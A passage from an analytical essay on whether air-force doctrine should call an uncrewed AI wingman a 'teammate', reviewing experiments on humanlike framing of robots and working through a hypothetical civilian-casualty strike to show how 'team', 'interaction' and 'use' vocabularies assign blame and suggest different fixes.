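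Imagining a robot as humanlike had a more consistent effect. In three studies, participants were 0.36 to 0.68 standard deviations more willing to work with a robot partner when they imagined it as more humanlike. But in two of these studies, the prompts also differed in how well the robot was expected to perform, so participants may have responded more to its expected performance than to its humanlike qualities. In the last study, participants who saw pictures of robots rated the more humanlike ones as less competent and were no more willing to work with them.

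| Study | What participants saw or imagined | Effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Human name and assistant's role, or "algorithm" | None detected |
| 1b | "Partner" named Archie, or "tool" labelled HAP | d = 0.36 |
| 2, 3a and 3b | A more or less humanlike robot, in the imagination | d between 0.36 and 0.68 |
| 4 | Pictures of more or less humanlike robots | None detected |

These results have limits for an air force. Participants imagined a colleague and reported an intention, but nobody worked with an AI, and Yan says the studies don't show a change in collaborative behaviour. Archie differed from HAP in name and role as well as in the word "partner", so we can't say which difference mattered. The records are also incomplete, since the original lists contained 101 more people than the final data and the surviving files don't show why each of them dropped out.

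#### Experiments in which people had to act

Two older studies come closer to measuring behaviour. In 1996 Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work with a computer. They varied whether participants shared a team identity with the computer and whether participants were told that they and the computer depended on each other. Interdependence made participants feel like part of a team, rate the computer's information more highly and conform to it more, but a shared identity alone had none of these effects.

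Walliser and colleagues found that participants who were told to treat a machine as a teammate sent it more messages but did not perform better. In a second experiment, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting, and their performance improved.

If a name alone has little effect, then banning "teammate" won't do much to stop pilots relying on a wingman when their lives depend on it, and adopting the word won't do much for coordination unless the air force also pays for the shared training. The word could still have indirect effects if it leads officials to fund that training or manufacturers to give the wingman a human voice. Laboratory experiments on individual users wouldn't detect those effects.

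An air force could test the direct effect in peacetime by giving two groups of cadets the same simulated wingman and the same training, and changing only the words in the manual and on the screen. The wingman would sometimes make planned mistakes, and the researchers would count how often cadets accepted its good decisions and its bad ones. They would need both counts, because a cadet who accepts everything would look like an excellent teammate when judged on the good decisions alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Archie's, they would need about 120 cadets in each group. That is feasible at an academy, but there are probably too few wingman pilots anywhere to run the experiment on them.

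### One strike in three vocabularies

Suppose an air force goes further than the American and Australian tests and lets an uncrewed wingman fire without a human approving each target. A squadron commander authorises it to attack any mobile missile launcher in a certain valley between 15:00 and 15:30. At 15:12 it finds and destroys a truck with a long folded mast. The truck is a drilling rig, and the attack kills two well-diggers.

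An inquiry learns that engineers had updated the wingman's recognition software five days earlier and that the pilot had trained only with the old version. The manufacturer had disclosed on page 40 of its test report that the new version mistook 2% of trucks with folded masts or cranes for launchers. Twenty seconds before firing, the wingman displayed "class uncertain" in small type. The pilot could have stopped the attack, but she was evading a missile and didn't see the warning.

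An officer could summarise the case truthfully in any of three ways:

- **Team:** "The wingman misidentified a civilian truck and did not get its doubts across to the pilot. Coordination within the team broke down."
- **Interaction:** "The system displayed a warning for twenty seconds. The operator did not respond to it."
- **Use:** "The squadron used an autonomous weapon in a valley where civilian trucks were working. The weapon struck one of them."

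The first summary names the wingman where it would normally name a culprit, and it omits the commander. It attributes the failure to a team of two, only one of whom can face a hearing. The second is more exact about what happened in the cockpit, but it begins twenty seconds before the strike, which makes the pilot look like the main cause. The third goes back to the decision to send the weapon into the valley, where most of the blame probably belongs, but "the squadron" still hides which officer made that decision. It also omits the engineers and whoever approved their update.

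The summaries do better on training. An investigator who thinks of a "team" will ask why the pilot and the new software had never flown together. One who thinks of "interaction" will ask whether any pilot would notice that message while dodging a missile, and can test this in a simulator. One who thinks of "use" will ask whether the commander's training covered what a 2% error rate means in a farming district.

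Suppose the valley contains one real launcher, which the software recognises 95% of the time, and 20 civilian trucks with folded masts or cranes, each of which it mistakes for a launcher 2% of the time. If the wingman looks at each vehicle once, on average it will identify 0.95 launchers correctly and 0.4 trucks wrongly. Nearly a third of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle.

The word that doctrine uses also affects which fix people are likely to choose. Engineers who think of a team might make the wingman hold its fire whenever it is uncertain and the pilot is silent, as a sensible human wingman would. Engineers who think of interaction might replace the small type with a spoken warning. An air force that thinks of use might forbid autonomous attacks wherever similar civilian vehicles are common. The ICRC's restriction to military objects wouldn't have been enough, because a missile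 launcher is a military object and the wingman had identified the truck as one. Requiring the commander to select particular vehicles from recent pictures would have helped more, because somebody would have looked at the truck.

The inquiry could adopt all three repairs and also write a summary that avoids all three words. The summary would say that the commander authorised attacks on launchers in a valley with about 20 similar trucks, and that the air force installed new recognition software without retraining the pilot. It would add that the software classified a drilling rig as a launcher and that its warning was too small for her to notice during an attack. This version is longer than the others, and the inquiry would still have to find out whether the commander had read page 40.
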